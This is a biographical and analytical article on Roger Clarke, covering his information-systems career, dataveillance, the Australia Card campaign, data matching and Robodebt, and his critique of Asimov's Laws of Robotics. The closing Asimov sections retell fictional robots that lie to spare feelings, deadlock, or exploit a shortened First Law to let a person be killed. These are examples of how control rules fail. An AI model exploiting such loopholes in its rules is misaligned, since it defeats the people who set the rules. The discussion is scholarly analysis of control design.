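# Roger Clarke: information-systems scholar, privacy advocate and analyst of Asimov's Laws of Robotics

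## Education, industry work, the Australian National University and Xamax

Roger Clarke is an Australian consultant and information-systems scholar who has written for more than forty years about how organisations use computers and personal data. He works from Canberra through his own company, Xamax Consultancy, and holds visiting posts at two Australian universities. Privacy specialists know him for the word "dataveillance", which means monitoring people through their data. He also figures in the history of ideas about controlling machines because of a two-part article in *IEEE Computer* (December 1993 and January 1994), in which he tested Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics as a design for real systems. The collections *Machine Ethics* (2011) and *Machine Ethics and Robot Ethics* (2020) reprinted the article, and both appear in the publication list on his University of New South Wales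 profile page, *Dr Roger Clarke*.

Most of the detail about Clarke's career comes from Clarke himself. The UNSW profile agrees with his account, but its wording is so close to that of his own biographies that he may well have supplied it.

### Why a computing subject sat in commerce faculties

Clarke took his first two degrees in commerce, which would be unusual for a computing specialist today but was natural at the time. In *Data Surveillance*, the introduction to his doctorate, Clarke (1995) described the information-systems discipline as concerned with information and its creation, management and use, especially inside organisations. Information-systems specialists of the period started from what a payroll office or a warehouse needed from a computer, while computer scientists worked on the machine and its systems software.

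Computer science and information systems developed in different parts of Australian universities. Clarke (2008) writes in *A Retrospective on the Information Systems Discipline in Australia* that computer science came out of departments of physics, engineering and mathematics, and largely avoided applications in business and government. Yet most of the new computers were going into administration. Government agencies alone had 34 by 1960, the year in which two insurers, AMP and MLC, apparently became the first Australian companies to install one. Accounting departments already taught people to keep and process records, so they began to teach the related computing. By 1968 at the latest, Phil Grouse was offering commerce students at UNSW full units on computers, programming languages and software development.

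This arrangement left the new discipline weak inside the universities. By the end of 1973, Australia had at least six professors of computer science and none of information systems. UNSW appointed the first information systems professor, Cyril Brookes, in 1974 and formed the first university department in the field that year. Clarke had finished his honours thesis at UNSW in 1972.

The discipline also had its own idea of what information is. Börje Langefors, who became a professor in Stockholm in 1965, wrote it as an equation:

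I = i(D, S, T)

Here I is the information, D the data, S what the recipient already knows from experience, T the time, and i the process of interpretation. The same data can therefore yield different information for different readers, or for one reader at different times. Clarke similarly defined information as data whose value depends on context. He contrasted both definitions with the measure of Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver, who treated information as the freedom of choice in selecting a message. Clarke thought that measure worked brilliantly for signals on a noisy line but very poorly for the problems of an organisation. The difference matters in practice when one agency judges people from records that another agency collected for its own purposes.

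Clarke also saw a split between national schools. He thought American researchers favoured a rationalist approach, suited to settings where one powerful party can dictate what a system must do, and tended to settle conflicts by appealing to a "greater good" defined by that party. British and Scandinavian researchers, in his view, allowed more room for ambiguity and rival points of view. He conceded that the contrast was an over-simplification, but he clearly sympathised with the British and Scandinavian side. His own training, though, was more numerate. The readings for his 1972 honours unit in management accounting covered nearly all the schools of thought that contributed to the discipline, but the "soft" systems thinking of the British school was not yet influential in Australia.

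Clarke's interest in the people affected by information systems seems to have come from outside the accounting syllabus. He traces it to a class that Graham Pont taught at UNSW in 1971, and then to the New South Wales Privacy Committee. The committee's founding executive member, Bill Orme, challenged him to supply an information-technology view of privacy, and Clarke worked on this between 1975 and 1977 alongside his ordinary job.

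### Industry work in Sydney, London and Zürich

Clarke (1995), in *Roger Clarke's Personalia Page*, counts 17 years in the information-technology industry before he became an academic in 1984. That count starts in 1967, about when he encountered his first cut-down version of the programming language Fortran. In the 2008 history, he instead dates the start of his professional life in information systems to 1971, when Neville Clissold hired him at Wormalds, an industrial corporation in Sydney. Clissold had graduated in 1965 from the Commonwealth government's Programmer in Training scheme, a year of classes and private study that supplied much of Australia's early computing workforce.

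For the next few years Clarke both worked and studied. His 1972 honours thesis was on a management-accounting topic related to information systems. His 1976 master's sub-thesis covered methods for designing and developing software in COBOL, then the main business programming language. He believes the sub-thesis was among the first in information systems in Australia beyond honours level. UNSW lists both degrees as commerce degrees in information systems.

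In 1971–72, as a systems analyst at an industrial company (evidently Wormalds), Clarke had little option but to design and write a payroll program himself for the firm's GE405 computer. In 1975, at a shipping company with 400 employees and a Honeywell 2000, he could choose among several ready-made payroll packages, and adapting one took little trouble. By his estimate, payroll had gone from custom-written programs to a mature market in packages in little more than a decade.

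He held professional positions in London and Zürich from 1977 to 1982. His publications up to 1982 concern building business software. His first conference paper, in Perth in 1976, was about structured programming in COBOL, and UNSW's *Select Publications* includes another from 1982 on generating on-line programs with a tool called DELTA. Clarke (1995), in *Roger Clarke's Home-Page*, describes his professional background as, in today's terms, that of a business analyst, who works out what an organisation needs before programmers build it. He later read Asimov's Laws in much the same way, as a specification that might or might not work.

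### The Australian National University and the 1988–95 research programme

Clarke first became an academic in 1984, when he joined the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, where he stayed until 1995. His personal page describes him in those years as "a senior Information Systems academic" but gives no formal rank, and the professorships in his biographies are all visiting ones. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) lists his affiliation as the Department of Commerce, so he was still in a commerce setting two decades after his honours year.

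From 1988 to 1995 he directed a research programme there on computer systems that cross the boundary of any single organisation, which he called supra-organisational systems. He sorted them by who takes part. Some link one organisation to another, and some link many to many. Others, for which he coined the term "extra-organisational", reach individuals and very small businesses, as cash machines and card payments in shops do. He also counted public systems, such as the bulletin-board network FidoNet, in which organisations are only incidental participants. At a world computing congress in Madrid in 1992 he presented extra-organisational systems as a challenge to software engineering. One difficulty may be that a bank can hardly train everyone who uses a cash machine, as an employer can train its own staff to use a system.

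Much of the programme's work concerned electronic data interchange (EDI), in which the computers of different organisations exchange documents such as orders and invoices directly. Clarke and his colleagues surveyed Commonwealth agencies about their EDI practices and intentions. Xamax Consultancy's *Supra-Organisational Research Programme* lists survey reports from 1990, 1992 and 1993 and a round of structured interviews in early 1994. By then Clarke described the surveys as a six-year longitudinal project. Other studies covered individual systems for on-line trading at a pig auction in Singapore, livestock marketing in Australia, and the handling of sea cargo.

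Clarke also worked on electronic payments. In 1989 and 1990 he published four articles on consumer funds transfer in Australia, two with co-authors. The first introduced the subject, and the others covered security, dispute handling and privacy. He wrote a case study of a card-payment system at the Swiss retailer Migros, and in 1994 he presented lessons to a Sydney audience from a multi-function smart-card project that the Swiss post and telecommunications authority had run since 1985.

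The same list contains his 1988 article on dataveillance and his papers on computer matching, the comparison of records about people held in separate databases. They belong there because a matching program is also a system that crosses organisational boundaries, although the people whose records it compares take no active part. Clarke found matching far harder to study than EDI. Commonwealth agencies took part in his EDI surveys, but he wrote that between 1987 and 1992 agencies told him nothing meaningful about their matching and used exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act to avoid providing documents.

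The Asimov articles are missing from the list, although they date from the programme's most productive years. Clarke grouped his work on Asimov with his miscellaneous interests.

### A doctorate by published work

Clarke did all of this without a doctorate. ANU's Rule 28 allowed a candidate to apply for one based on published work, provided that the collection matched a thesis in quantity and academic quality. He submitted his collection in August 1995 under the title *Data Surveillance: Theory, Practice & Policy*. A series of administrative errors delayed it until late 1996, and the university conferred the degree in April 1997.

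The collection consists of thirteen refereed papers, two of them written with the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf, and a short unrefereed epilogue. The earliest paper dates from 1984, and seven came out between December 1993 and June 1995. The Asimov articles appeared at the start of that period but are not part of the doctorate. The dataveillance article preceded the degree by nine years and the Asimov articles preceded it by more than three, so the date of the degree is a poor guide to the order of his ideas.

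Clarke wrote in his introduction that government secrecy had left him with much less "hard" information than he wanted, but that he considered the subject important enough to publish with what he had.

### Xamax Consultancy

Clarke says he went "back" into full-time consultancy after leaving ANU in 1995, which implies that he had consulted before. Xamax already existed by January 1989, when it issued his paper on expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. He was a full-time academic at the time. In May 1991 the company produced a 70-page report on EDI and Commonwealth purchasing, which Clarke wrote with P. Colvin for the Department of Administrative Services. His short biographies and UNSW profile do not give the year or place of the company's founding. Its present address is in Canberra, but it may have been founded elsewhere, because Clarke had worked in three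 other cities before he arrived there.

Xamax advises on strategy and policy in electronic business, information infrastructure, and data surveillance and privacy. Clarke describes the work as interpreting technology for executives and managers. He also gives expert evidence. His biography, *Roger Clarke* (2005), lists patents, smart cards, domain names and defamation on the web among the topics. Since February 2009 Xamax has also run his website, which ANU had hosted from 1994. The site holds more than 2,000 documents, and he writes that most of them come from his consulting and research.

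In Clarke's work on EDI, research gave him expertise to sell, and consulting commissions kept him in contact with the agencies he was studying. He published a survey of Commonwealth agencies through the university in September 1990, wrote the purchasing report for a government department through Xamax eight months later, and completed a survey of purchasing-related EDI for a government steering committee in May 1992.

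Such an arrangement raises doubts about independence, since a consultant may hesitate to criticise a client. Clarke partly addressed this in his doctorate, stressing that the submission rested only on peer-reviewed papers and not on his many consulting reports. In the epilogue, a 1988 opinion piece from *MIS Quarterly*, he went further and argued that detachment was the wrong aim. He believed that information technology affects people so heavily that researchers who help organisations use it are already engineering those organisations and the society around them, and cannot claim to be detached. He still wanted to keep the scientific ideals of independence and repeatability. The piece does not resolve the tension between involvement and independence, but it explains why he saw no need to choose between scholarship, paid advice and public campaigning.

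### Visiting posts and fellowships

Clarke maintained ties with universities throughout. He was a visiting professor at the University of Bern in 1987–88 and at Johannes Kepler University in Linz, Austria, in 1992. IEEE's *Roger Clarke*, a speaker's biography, places his Swiss and Austrian professorships in *Wirtschaftsinformatik*, the counterpart of information systems in German-speaking countries. Some of the work in his research programme is connected to the Linz post. In November 1992 he co-edited a German-language volume on EDI in Austria, and the programme's list includes a Linz student's 1993 thesis on EDI in Austrian banking.

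He was a guest lecturer at the European Business School in Germany in 2002–03 and a visiting professor at the University of Hong Kong from 2002 to 2007. According to The Conversation, the Hong Kong post was in electronic commerce, within the engineering faculty. His longest visiting posts are in computer science at ANU and in law at UNSW. He held both by January 2009 and still holds them, and UNSW now gives his title as Visiting Professorial Fellow. None of his later university posts is in a commerce faculty, which fits his work's shift towards regulation.

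The Australian Computer Society, the profession's national body, made Clarke a fellow in 1986, two years after he became an academic. The Association for Information Systems, the discipline's international scholarly society, made him a fellow in 2012.

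## Dataveillance and the campaigns for privacy in Australia

### The Australia Card, 1985–87

In 1985 the Australian government proposed a national identity scheme to catch tax evaders, and soon added welfare fraud and illegal immigration to its targets. It named the scheme the Australia Card and gave the card the national colours, green and gold. Clarke (1987), in *Just Another Piece of Plastic for your Wallet*, traced the idea to a tax lobbyist, Eric Risstrom, who apparently suggested it to the Prime Minister, Bob Hawke, in March 1985.

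The card depended on a central register of the whole population. The Health Insurance Commission, which ran the public health scheme Medicare, planned to compare more than two dozen databases from nine agencies with its Medicare register to produce a list of probable identities. Everyone, including babies, would then have to apply for a card, attend an interview, and supply a signature and a photograph. After that, people would need the card to start a job, claim a benefit or open a bank account, and employers and banks would report to the Tax Office using the card's number. Thousands of clerks in at least three agencies could open any record from more than 2,000 terminals across the country.

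Clarke published on the scheme almost from the start. He issued a paper through Xamax in July 1985, wrote about costs and benefits for the Centre for Independent Studies in February 1986, and set out his full case in the journal *Prometheus* in June 1987. Much of that case was about whether the system would work and whether it would pay, as one would expect from a business analyst.

Clarke doubted that the register could be accurate. The Commission had issued Medicare cards for 15.8 million people when official statisticians put the population at 15.2 million. The surplus did little harm under Medicare, where doctors' invoices were the real control, but the government now wanted to use the same register to prove who people were. He also estimated that more than 20% of its 16 million addresses would change every year.

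Clarke also doubted the promised savings. The Department of Social Security had testified that most overpayments arose because people misunderstood or misstated their circumstances, which an identity check would not reveal. The government expected to gain $1.3 billion over ten years from action against illegal immigration. Clarke replied that this figure made sense only if officials could find and remove all 60,000 illegal immigrants promptly and at no cost, and if no more arrived. The government had left out what employers and banks would spend on changing their systems.

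Clarke also expected the scheme to grow, and his best evidence came from the government itself. The Commission had advised ministers that they could begin with less sensitive data and add more once the public had accepted the system. Cabinet considered 37 additional uses in a single day.

The Senate, where the government lacked a majority, rejected the Bill in late 1986 and again in April 1987. Hawke used the second rejection as grounds to call an election for every seat in both houses, and won it in July. If the Senate refused the same Bill once more, he could call a joint sitting, which would very probably pass it.

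The Australian Privacy Foundation, a new lobby group with many well-known members, launched its campaign against the card in Sydney on 31 August. Polls in late 1986 had shown about 60% in favour of the card and 30% against, and those proportions now reversed. *The Australian* received 526 letters about it in less than a fortnight, 475 of them hostile. Between 20,000 and 30,000 people marched in Perth on 23 September. On the same day the Opposition pointed out that the scheme could not start without a separate regulation, which the Senate could disallow. Ewart Smith, a retired senior official, had noticed the flaw and told an Opposition senator. The government withdrew the Bill within days.

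Clarke's part in this outcome seems to have been modest. The Australian Privacy Foundation's history of the campaign credits Simon Davies, then a journalist, with assembling the coalition. It describes Clarke and Graham Greenleaf as senior academics who had researched the proposal and spoken against it "without the impact they had sought". It credits celebrities, including the cricketer Greg Chappell and the rock musician Peter Garrett, with drawing the media to the launch. The history is not an independent account, because it relies on participants' memories and papers and Clarke later chaired the Foundation, but the Foundation had no obvious reason to play down his role. In *The Loose Cannon* (2004), Davies treats the 1987 campaign as a case of mass public opposition.

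The two accounts differ over the legal flaw. Clarke wrote that two former public servants had scuttled the scheme, while the Foundation's history presents the flaw as a face-saving excuse for a government that already wanted to drop it. The accounts are compatible, because a government with public support could probably have fixed the Bill and tried again.

The government turned instead to the Tax File Number, which the Tax Office already used, and strengthened it in 1988. Parliament passed Australia's first national privacy statute alongside the change, which it had approved on the understanding that only the Tax Office would use the number. Other uses appeared within a year, and in 1990 the government proposed extending the number to the entire welfare sector. Clarke calls such expansion "function creep".

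### From watching suspects to watching populations

Clarke developed his theory of surveillance while the card was still under consideration. In *Information technology and dataveillance*, published in the *Communications of the ACM*, Clarke (1988) argued that data surveillance was replacing conventional methods and called for stronger safeguards and a formal policy framework. He defined dataveillance as "the systematic use of personal data systems" to investigate or monitor "the actions or communications of one or more persons".

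In *Dataveillance*, a version of his argument for general readers, Clarke (1994) explained that inefficiency used to protect people's privacy. Organisations' records were scattered, hard to find and hard to copy. Following someone in person was also expensive, so most states did it only to people who had already attracted attention. Officials might choose these targets badly or unfairly, but they could not afford to follow very many. Clarke noted exceptions such as East Germany, which paid for physical surveillance on a huge scale.

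Computers removed this limit. Once an organisation's records are machine-readable, checking one more person costs very little, so it no longer needs a reason to suspect that person first. Clarke therefore expected monitoring to spread from suspects to whole populations, starting with groups the state already held plenty of data on. He noted that welfare recipients and government employees had received most of the attention so far.

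Clarke called the monitoring of an already identified person "personal dataveillance". In "mass dataveillance", an organisation monitors a whole group to find people of interest or to deter misconduct. Both can use the same technique. For example, when a benefits office compares an applicant's statements with other databases, this is personal dataveillance if the office has reason to doubt that applicant, and mass dataveillance if it checks every applicant.

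The cost argument is persuasive, but while comparing records may be cheap, acting on the results is often expensive. The Tax Office needed an average of 500 staff in 1988 for a programme that compared bank interest with tax returns. Cheap computing also cannot explain why agencies continue with programmes that save little money. Clarke argued that they continue because ministers and officials want the public to see them acting, and care less about whether the action works.

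Clarke called the data that organisations monitor in dataveillance a "digital persona". *Why People Are Scared of the Public Sector* (1993) defines it as a model of someone's public personality, built from data and used as a proxy for the individual. He borrowed "persona" from the psychologist Carl Jung, who used it for the personality people present to the world. In a 1994 article he applied the idea to the internet and predicted that organisations would monitor people's real lives through their behaviour online.

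Many of the dangers Clarke described follow from treating the model as the person. An agency may hold wrong data or misread data that another agency collected for a different purpose. The person affected often cannot see the error and may need a specialised lawyer to dispute it. Clarke also feared that people would come to distrust government and the legal system, and that a government could use its records to discredit opponents. In an interview, Clarke (2014) said this political danger had motivated him most, because people who know they are being watched become less willing to speak, associate and act.

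Clarke had little faith in natural restraints, such as officials' morality or the wish to avoid waste, and he considered professional codes of ethics mostly statements of aspiration. He wanted laws that made abusive dataveillance illegal and allowed regulators or members of the public to sue the organisations responsible. He did not ask for a ban, as he accepted that dataveillance could find people in need of help as well as people who threatened others. He thought each society should strike its own balance democratically.

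### The origin of the word

Clarke used the word "dataveillance" before the 1988 article that many writers give as its origin. Clarke (2025), in *Digiveillance as a Legitimate IS Research Domain*, traces it to a paper he gave at a Macquarie University symposium in September 1986. The bibliography of his 1987 Australia Card article lists that paper, with the word in its title, so the earlier date does not depend on his memory decades later.

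Clarke was not the first to use the word "dataveillance". He reports in *Roger Clarke's Dataveillance and Information Privacy Home-Page* that the Oxford English Dictionary, which added the word in March 2012, records two earlier uses. He says he did not know of them and claims the credit because nobody had cited them. It is fairest to say that he coined the word independently in 1986 and that his 1988 article brought it into general use.

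Citation counts for Clarke's article vary with the index and the date. The Australian Privacy Foundation gave a Google Scholar count of 284 in a submission apparently from August 2011. Clarke puts the total at 1,000 by mid-2019, without naming an index. The ANU research portal showed 615 citations in Scopus in May 2026. That number is probably lower because Scopus covers a narrower range of publications than Google Scholar. *Data Mining and Internet Profiling*, a law review article, takes its definition of dataveillance from a 1991 reprint of Clarke's article.

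Clarke has since decided that the word "dataveillance" covers too little. It described the use of data that organisations already had, but many now collect data expressly to watch people. In 2025 he proposed "digiveillance" for surveillance that relies on data that is digital from the outset.

### Fieldwork on computer matching

Clarke tested parts of his theory on computer matching, which is a form of mass dataveillance because an agency processes everyone's records to find the few that interest it. Between 1987 and 1992 he conducted structured interviews with practitioners in the United States and Australia, and he wrote case studies in which he checked several sources of evidence against one another.

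The Department of Social Security was one of the Australian agencies that refused Clarke documents. It answered his 1987 request only in general terms, mentioning data from departments dealing with student assistance, tax, veterans and illegal immigrants. Clarke (1994) wrote in *Information Technology & People* that government documents from before and after his request show that the department exchanged data with a much wider range of organisations.

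Clarke first wrote up the matching research as one long monograph for the journal *Computing Surveys*. By his account, an associate editor supported it after two years of refereeing and revision, but a new editor rejected it because of its subject. He divided the work into three papers and published them elsewhere in 1994 and 1995.

The main finding was that matching is difficult to do properly, and that its risks fall on the people whose records are matched, with very few falling on the agency. A false match wastes a little staff time, but the person wrongly identified may lose a payment and then have to prove a mistake in records they have probably never seen. Clarke noted that Australian law had already reversed the burden of proof in tax assessments and in some child support cases.

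Clarke was campaigning against some of these agencies while he studied them. He acknowledged that "missionary zeal" can lead researchers to confirm what they already believe, and said he took great care to keep his research separate from his advocacy and consulting. Outsiders can't easily check how well he kept them separate, but several of his most telling figures come from government reports, which makes them less vulnerable to the charge of bias.

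### The case for data matching and Clarke's reply

Defenders of data matching could point to lost tax revenue. The Australian Taxation Office told a Senate committee in 1988 that individuals were failing to report 8–12% of the interest they should have declared, at a cost of $300–500 million in tax. Banks and other institutions sent the office about 15 million reports of interest a year, and it could match about 65% of that data to taxpayers. It later said the programme had raised $140 million in 1988. The programme had an average staff of 500, so this comes to $280,000 per employee, which looks like a good return.

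Fairness is another argument for matching, because honest taxpayers pay more or receive fewer services when others hide income. Matching can also reveal that someone is entitled to a higher benefit, although Clarke found that agencies rarely used it for this. In the United States, the Reagan administration promoted matching as a way to make government more efficient, and one estimate put the number of programmes there at 500 by 1986.

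Clarke accepted much of this. He wrote that efficiency and equity required matching, and he conceded that any right to privacy gives people some ability to get away with misdemeanours. But he argued that agencies should match records only where they could justify it and under effective controls, and that they often claimed success without good evidence.

His best-known example is Project Match, which the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare ran in 1977. Officials compared the records of about 78% of the people receiving a major family welfare benefit with the payroll records of some 3 million federal employees. This produced 33,000 raw matches, which officials reduced to 7,100. They investigated 638, which led to 55 prosecutions. Clarke counted about 35 convictions, or roughly one for every 940 raw matches. All were for minor offences, and they resulted in no prison sentences and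 less than $10,000 in fines. The project's supporters still called it a great success.

Australian figures showed a similar pattern. In one of the Department of Social Security's matching programmes, only about 0.5% of raw matches led to a reduced benefit and 0.2% to the recovery of a debt. Clarke compared data matching to driftnet fishing.

A programme with low percentages may still save money. A computer can discard most false matches cheaply, and finding a few large overpayments might cover the cost of the search. Convictions also understate the benefits if an agency stops wrongful payments without prosecuting anyone, or if people become more honest because they expect checks. Settling the question would require a full comparison of costs and benefits, including the harm to people wrongly picked out. Clarke complained that agencies seldom made such comparisons, and usually made them badly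 when they did.

An official review supported him in at least one case. The Health Insurance Commission wanted a central database with details of every prescription in Australia, partly to detect fraud by doctors. The Auditor-General and the Department of Finance examined the plan in advance, found that the Commission had overstated the savings and recommended against it. The proposal went no further at the time.

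### Robodebt

Clarke returned to data matching because of Robodebt, a scheme in which the Australian government compared tax records with welfare records and demanded repayment from people who seemed to have been overpaid. He published a case study of the scheme with Katina Michael and Roba Abbas in 2024, and has also cited it in arguments about opaque software.

Robodebt's central error was averaging annual income. Australian welfare recipients report their income every fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight depends on it. Officials divided the Tax Office's annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. This works for someone with steady earnings, but it can be badly wrong for a student or casual worker who is employed for only part of the year.

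In a simplified, invented case, a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, a total of $26,000, and claims no benefit. She then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The full benefit is $600 a fortnight, and a claimant loses 50 cents of it for every dollar earned above $200. Averaging her earnings over all 26 fortnights gives an income of $1,000 a fortnight, so her benefit appears to fall by half of $800, or $400 a fortnight.

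| | Her real income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $600 | $200 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $7,800 | $2,600 |
| Benefit she received | $7,800 | $7,800 |
| Apparent debt | $0 | $5,200 |

Her tax record is accurate and she has told the welfare agency the truth, but she now appears to owe $5,200. The debt comes entirely from using an annual figure to assess particular fortnights. To clear it, she would have to find payslips that might be several years old. Clarke had warned about both problems decades earlier, in his writing on data taken out of context and on who bears the risk of a match.

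In November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, the Commonwealth conceded that a debt raised from averaged income was not valid. Clarke has described the Robodebt scheme as a vicious assault on poorer Australians and blames politicians and senior officials for it.

### Advocacy and privacy impact assessments

From 1972 to 1975, Clarke led lobbying by the New South Wales branch of the Australian Computer Society against privacy legislation that he thought might damage the young computer industry. He now says he was "too successful", because the state passed no substantive privacy law until 1998. He later came to support privacy law, and between 1978 and 1980 he wrote papers for the judge Michael Kirby on the design of international privacy guidelines for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

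Clarke helped found the Australian Privacy Foundation in 1987, sat on its board from that year and chaired it from 2006 to 2014. He has also held positions with Privacy International, a London-based campaign group, and Electronic Frontiers Australia, which campaigns for civil liberties online. He received the Australian Privacy Medal in 2009.

Early in Clarke's time as chair, the Foundation campaigned against the Access Card, a proposed card for health and welfare services that he regarded as another version of the Australia Card. That plan also collapsed. Clarke says the Foundation kept the media well informed, but that the immediate cause was a critical Senate committee report. The committee's chair, Brett Mason, belonged to the governing party and had written unflatteringly about privacy advocates. In the 2011 submission, the Foundation drew on Clarke's work to propose that mass surveillance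 systems detect only behaviour that seriously harms the public, and that their operators destroy any data that proves irrelevant.

The campaigns did not produce the laws Clarke wanted. In *Notes for an Interview on Dataveillance* (2020), he called the 1988 Privacy Act minimalist and said that later changes had left it almost valueless. He thought Europe had done much better because its regulators enforce the law and impose large fines.

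Clarke influenced practice more directly through privacy impact assessment, which examines how a system would affect people's privacy before it is built. The Australia Card shows why the timing matters. Its proposed watchdog, the Data Protection Agency, would have been set up more than two years after planning began, too late to change anything but the details. An assessment at the start could have addressed whether the country needed a population register at all.

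Clarke published guidelines for privacy impact assessments in 1998 and reviewed those of government agencies in 1999 and 2006. In 2007, as a paid consultant, he was lead author of a handbook on the assessments for the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. He also contributed to the regulator's accompanying study of how other countries used them. The regulator issued a second version of the handbook in June 2009 and replaced it with a code of practice in 2014.

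## The 1993–94 articles on Asimov's Laws of Robotics

### Expert systems and the 1988 opinion piece

Clarke's first work on artificial intelligence concerned rule-based expert systems. In *Contributions in the 'Artifical Intelligence' (AI) Space*, Clarke (2025) dates these "first forays" to the end of the 1980s and says he has never been a practitioner in any part of AI. He approached the programs as a consultant who wanted to know whether they were worth buying and who would pay when they went wrong.

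The law gave few clear answers. Clarke (1988), in *Legal Aspects of Knowledge-Based Technology*, concluded that doubts about ownership and liability might hold back commercial use. Some programs could already derive rules from past cases. Clarke (1989), in *Property Rights in Knowledge-Based Products and Applications*, warned that a court might find no human author behind such rules and refuse them copyright.

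Liability was just as uncertain. In August 1988 the Australian Law Reform Commission proposed that producers should bear the losses that unsafe goods cause. In *Who Is Liable for Software Errors?* (1989), Clarke pointed out that a court could treat an expert system's rules as inert data, like the text of a book, and so exclude them from the proposed law. He thought it especially desirable for producers to bear the risk when software acts directly on the world, as in controlling a chemical process, because no person intervenes between the program's decision and its effect.

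In his January 1989 paper on the risks of expert systems, Clarke wrote that these systems lacked common sense, were hard to test, and could deteriorate as staff added new rules to old ones whose purpose nobody remembered. A program meant only to advise could end up making the decision if its user was not sceptical enough. He concluded that business needed "complementary intelligence", machines that make up for human weaknesses, more than it needed artificial intelligence. Two years later he described how each generation of software had moved developers further from the details of what the machine does. With neural networks, he wrote, the developer no longer has to understand the subject and "merely pours experience into the machine".

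In *Economic, Legal and Social Implications of Information Technology*, an opinion piece in *MIS Quarterly*, Clarke (1988) argued that computing professionals should treat the consequences of their work as part of the work. He objected to leaving the subject to sociologists or to specialists' spare time. About three years earlier he had taken over the Australian Computer Society's Social Implications Committee, and in 1986 he persuaded the society to add economic and legal implications to the committee's remit. In lecture notes, Clarke (1999) recalled that he had found the old title too "wet" to be taken seriously. When the committee discussed the Australia Card, it concentrated on the scheme's technical basis and economic merit, on which it could speak with authority.

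### Why Clarke wrote about Asimov

Clarke cites only one of his own works in the Asimov articles, the opinion piece. He uses it to support the claim that software professionals can no longer regard the implications of information technology as someone else's problem.

The articles begin with Asimov's death in April 1992. Clarke admits that analysing fictional laws may seem unfair to their author, but says the Laws had become so familiar to roboticists and software developers that they influenced the course of robotics, "if only subconsciously". He mentions Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot and traced his fascination with robots to reading Asimov as a teenager. This influence explains why the Laws deserved attention, but not why Clarke in particular took them up. He gives no reason in his 2025 account of his AI writing either.

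Any link between the Asimov articles and his earlier work is therefore an inference, though some passages support it. Part 2 repeats the phrase "complementary intelligence". Clarke also counts shop payment systems, which he had studied for years, among the systems that already behave like robots. He cites consumers' involvement in designing them as a good precedent. He warns of an "information imperative", the tendency to put administrative efficiency and rich data first, and notes that citizens and employees had begun to object to the collection of personal data. One reason for caution is that Clarke included his papers on the law of expert systems in *Supra-Organisational Research Programme Publications* but left out the Asimov articles.

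### The Laws as a design

Asimov was tired of stories in which a robot destroys its creator. He wanted to write about machines that engineers had designed, and in 1940 he and the editor John W. Campbell worked out three rules for them:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm.
2. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. It must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

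The rules first appeared in the 1942 story "Runaround". In Asimov's fiction, manufacturers build them into every robot's "positronic" brain, so a robot physically cannot break them.

Clarke treated the stories as a thought experiment in design. Asimov had specified a control system and then, over 45 years, imagined it at work in many situations. Clarke wanted to know whether such a system could control real machines, so he set aside literary questions and grouped the stories by the problems they exposed. Part 1 describes seven such problems.

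### Words, judgment and complexity

The first problem is that the Laws depend on words with no fixed meaning. In one story a man orders a robot to pull a bar towards itself "firmly". The robot is much stronger than he is, so it bends the bar and ruins an experiment. "Harm" is even harder to define, because it may include hurt feelings. One mind-reading robot tells people what they want to hear, since the truth would upset them. A manufacturer could even define "human being" by skin colour or accent, and its robots could then injure everyone else without breaking the First Law.

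A robot must use judgment to apply the Laws. In Asimov's first robot story, Robbie saves a girl from a tractor by snatching her up so fast that he knocks the breath out of her. He hurts her slightly to prevent something worse, which the wording of the First Law does not clearly allow. In harder cases, a robot may have to weigh a likely minor injury to one person against an unlikely but serious injury to another, or decide whether to obey a child or a criminal. The First Law also does not cover the case of a terrorist who threatens many lives. In several stories Asimov lets robots harm one person to save more, and one character explains that the robots go by the number of people because any finer judgment would take too long.

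These adjustments make the system very complex. In the later novels, the strength of each Law varies with the robot's programming and the circumstances. Harm by action usually counts for more than harm by inaction, and the Third Law is stronger on some planets than on others. Clarke observed that a person would need education, concentration and composure to work out what such a robot would do, and might find it easier to let the robot decide.

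### The robot that ran in circles

"Runaround" shows how two Laws can cancel each other out. On Mercury, a man sends a robot named Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. He gives the order without urgency, so the Second Law acts only weakly. Speedy is expensive, so its makers have strengthened the Third Law, and a danger near the pool could destroy the robot.

Some invented numbers illustrate the effect. Suppose the order pulls Speedy towards the pool with a constant force of 4, and self-protection pushes it away with a force of 40 divided by its distance from the pool in metres. At 20 metres the push is only 2, so Speedy advances. At 8 metres it is 5, so Speedy retreats. The forces balance at 10 metres, and since the danger is the same from every side, the points of balance form a ring around the pool, which Speedy keeps circling. One of the men breaks the deadlock by putting himself in danger,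 which triggers the much stronger First Law.

If the Laws were strictly ranked, Speedy would have gone to the pool, because any order would override self-protection. But then a careless remark could destroy a valuable machine, so a manufacturer might prefer to weigh the Laws against each other. Strict ranking also would not prevent deadlock within a single Law, for example when two people are in equal danger and the robot can save only one.

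Clarke suggested that robots should recognise a deadlock and either choose at random or change something small, such as their position, and then reconsider. A small change of position would not help Speedy, which would return to the ring from either side. A random choice would work, but it would make the robot unpredictable, and Clarke himself listed the power to make arbitrary decisions among the ways people could lose control of a robot.

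Clarke noticed a related problem with orders to wait. A robot told to do nothing until someone speaks its name may stand by while a person is hurt, and an intruder could disable a robotic guard by telling it to wait. Asimov does not seem to have explored whether the Laws still apply to a waiting robot.

### The robot with half a First Law

In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), people at a research base work for short periods in gamma radiation that does them little harm. Their robots keep "rescuing" them, so officials obtain some robots with a shortened First Law, which forbids them to injure a human being but does not require them to prevent harm.

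The change looks minor, but it makes killing possible. Clarke repeats an example from the story, in which a robot holds a heavy weight above a person:

1. The robot lets go. It knows that it is fast enough to catch the weight, so at this point it is not injuring anyone.
2. The weight falls. Gravity is now causing the danger, and the robot only has to decide whether to step in.
3. The shortened Law does not require it to step in, so it may let the weight hit the person.

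The robot obeys the rule at every step. The full First Law would require it to catch the weight. The deleted clause therefore also supported the ban on causing injury, though the officials had treated the two as separate.

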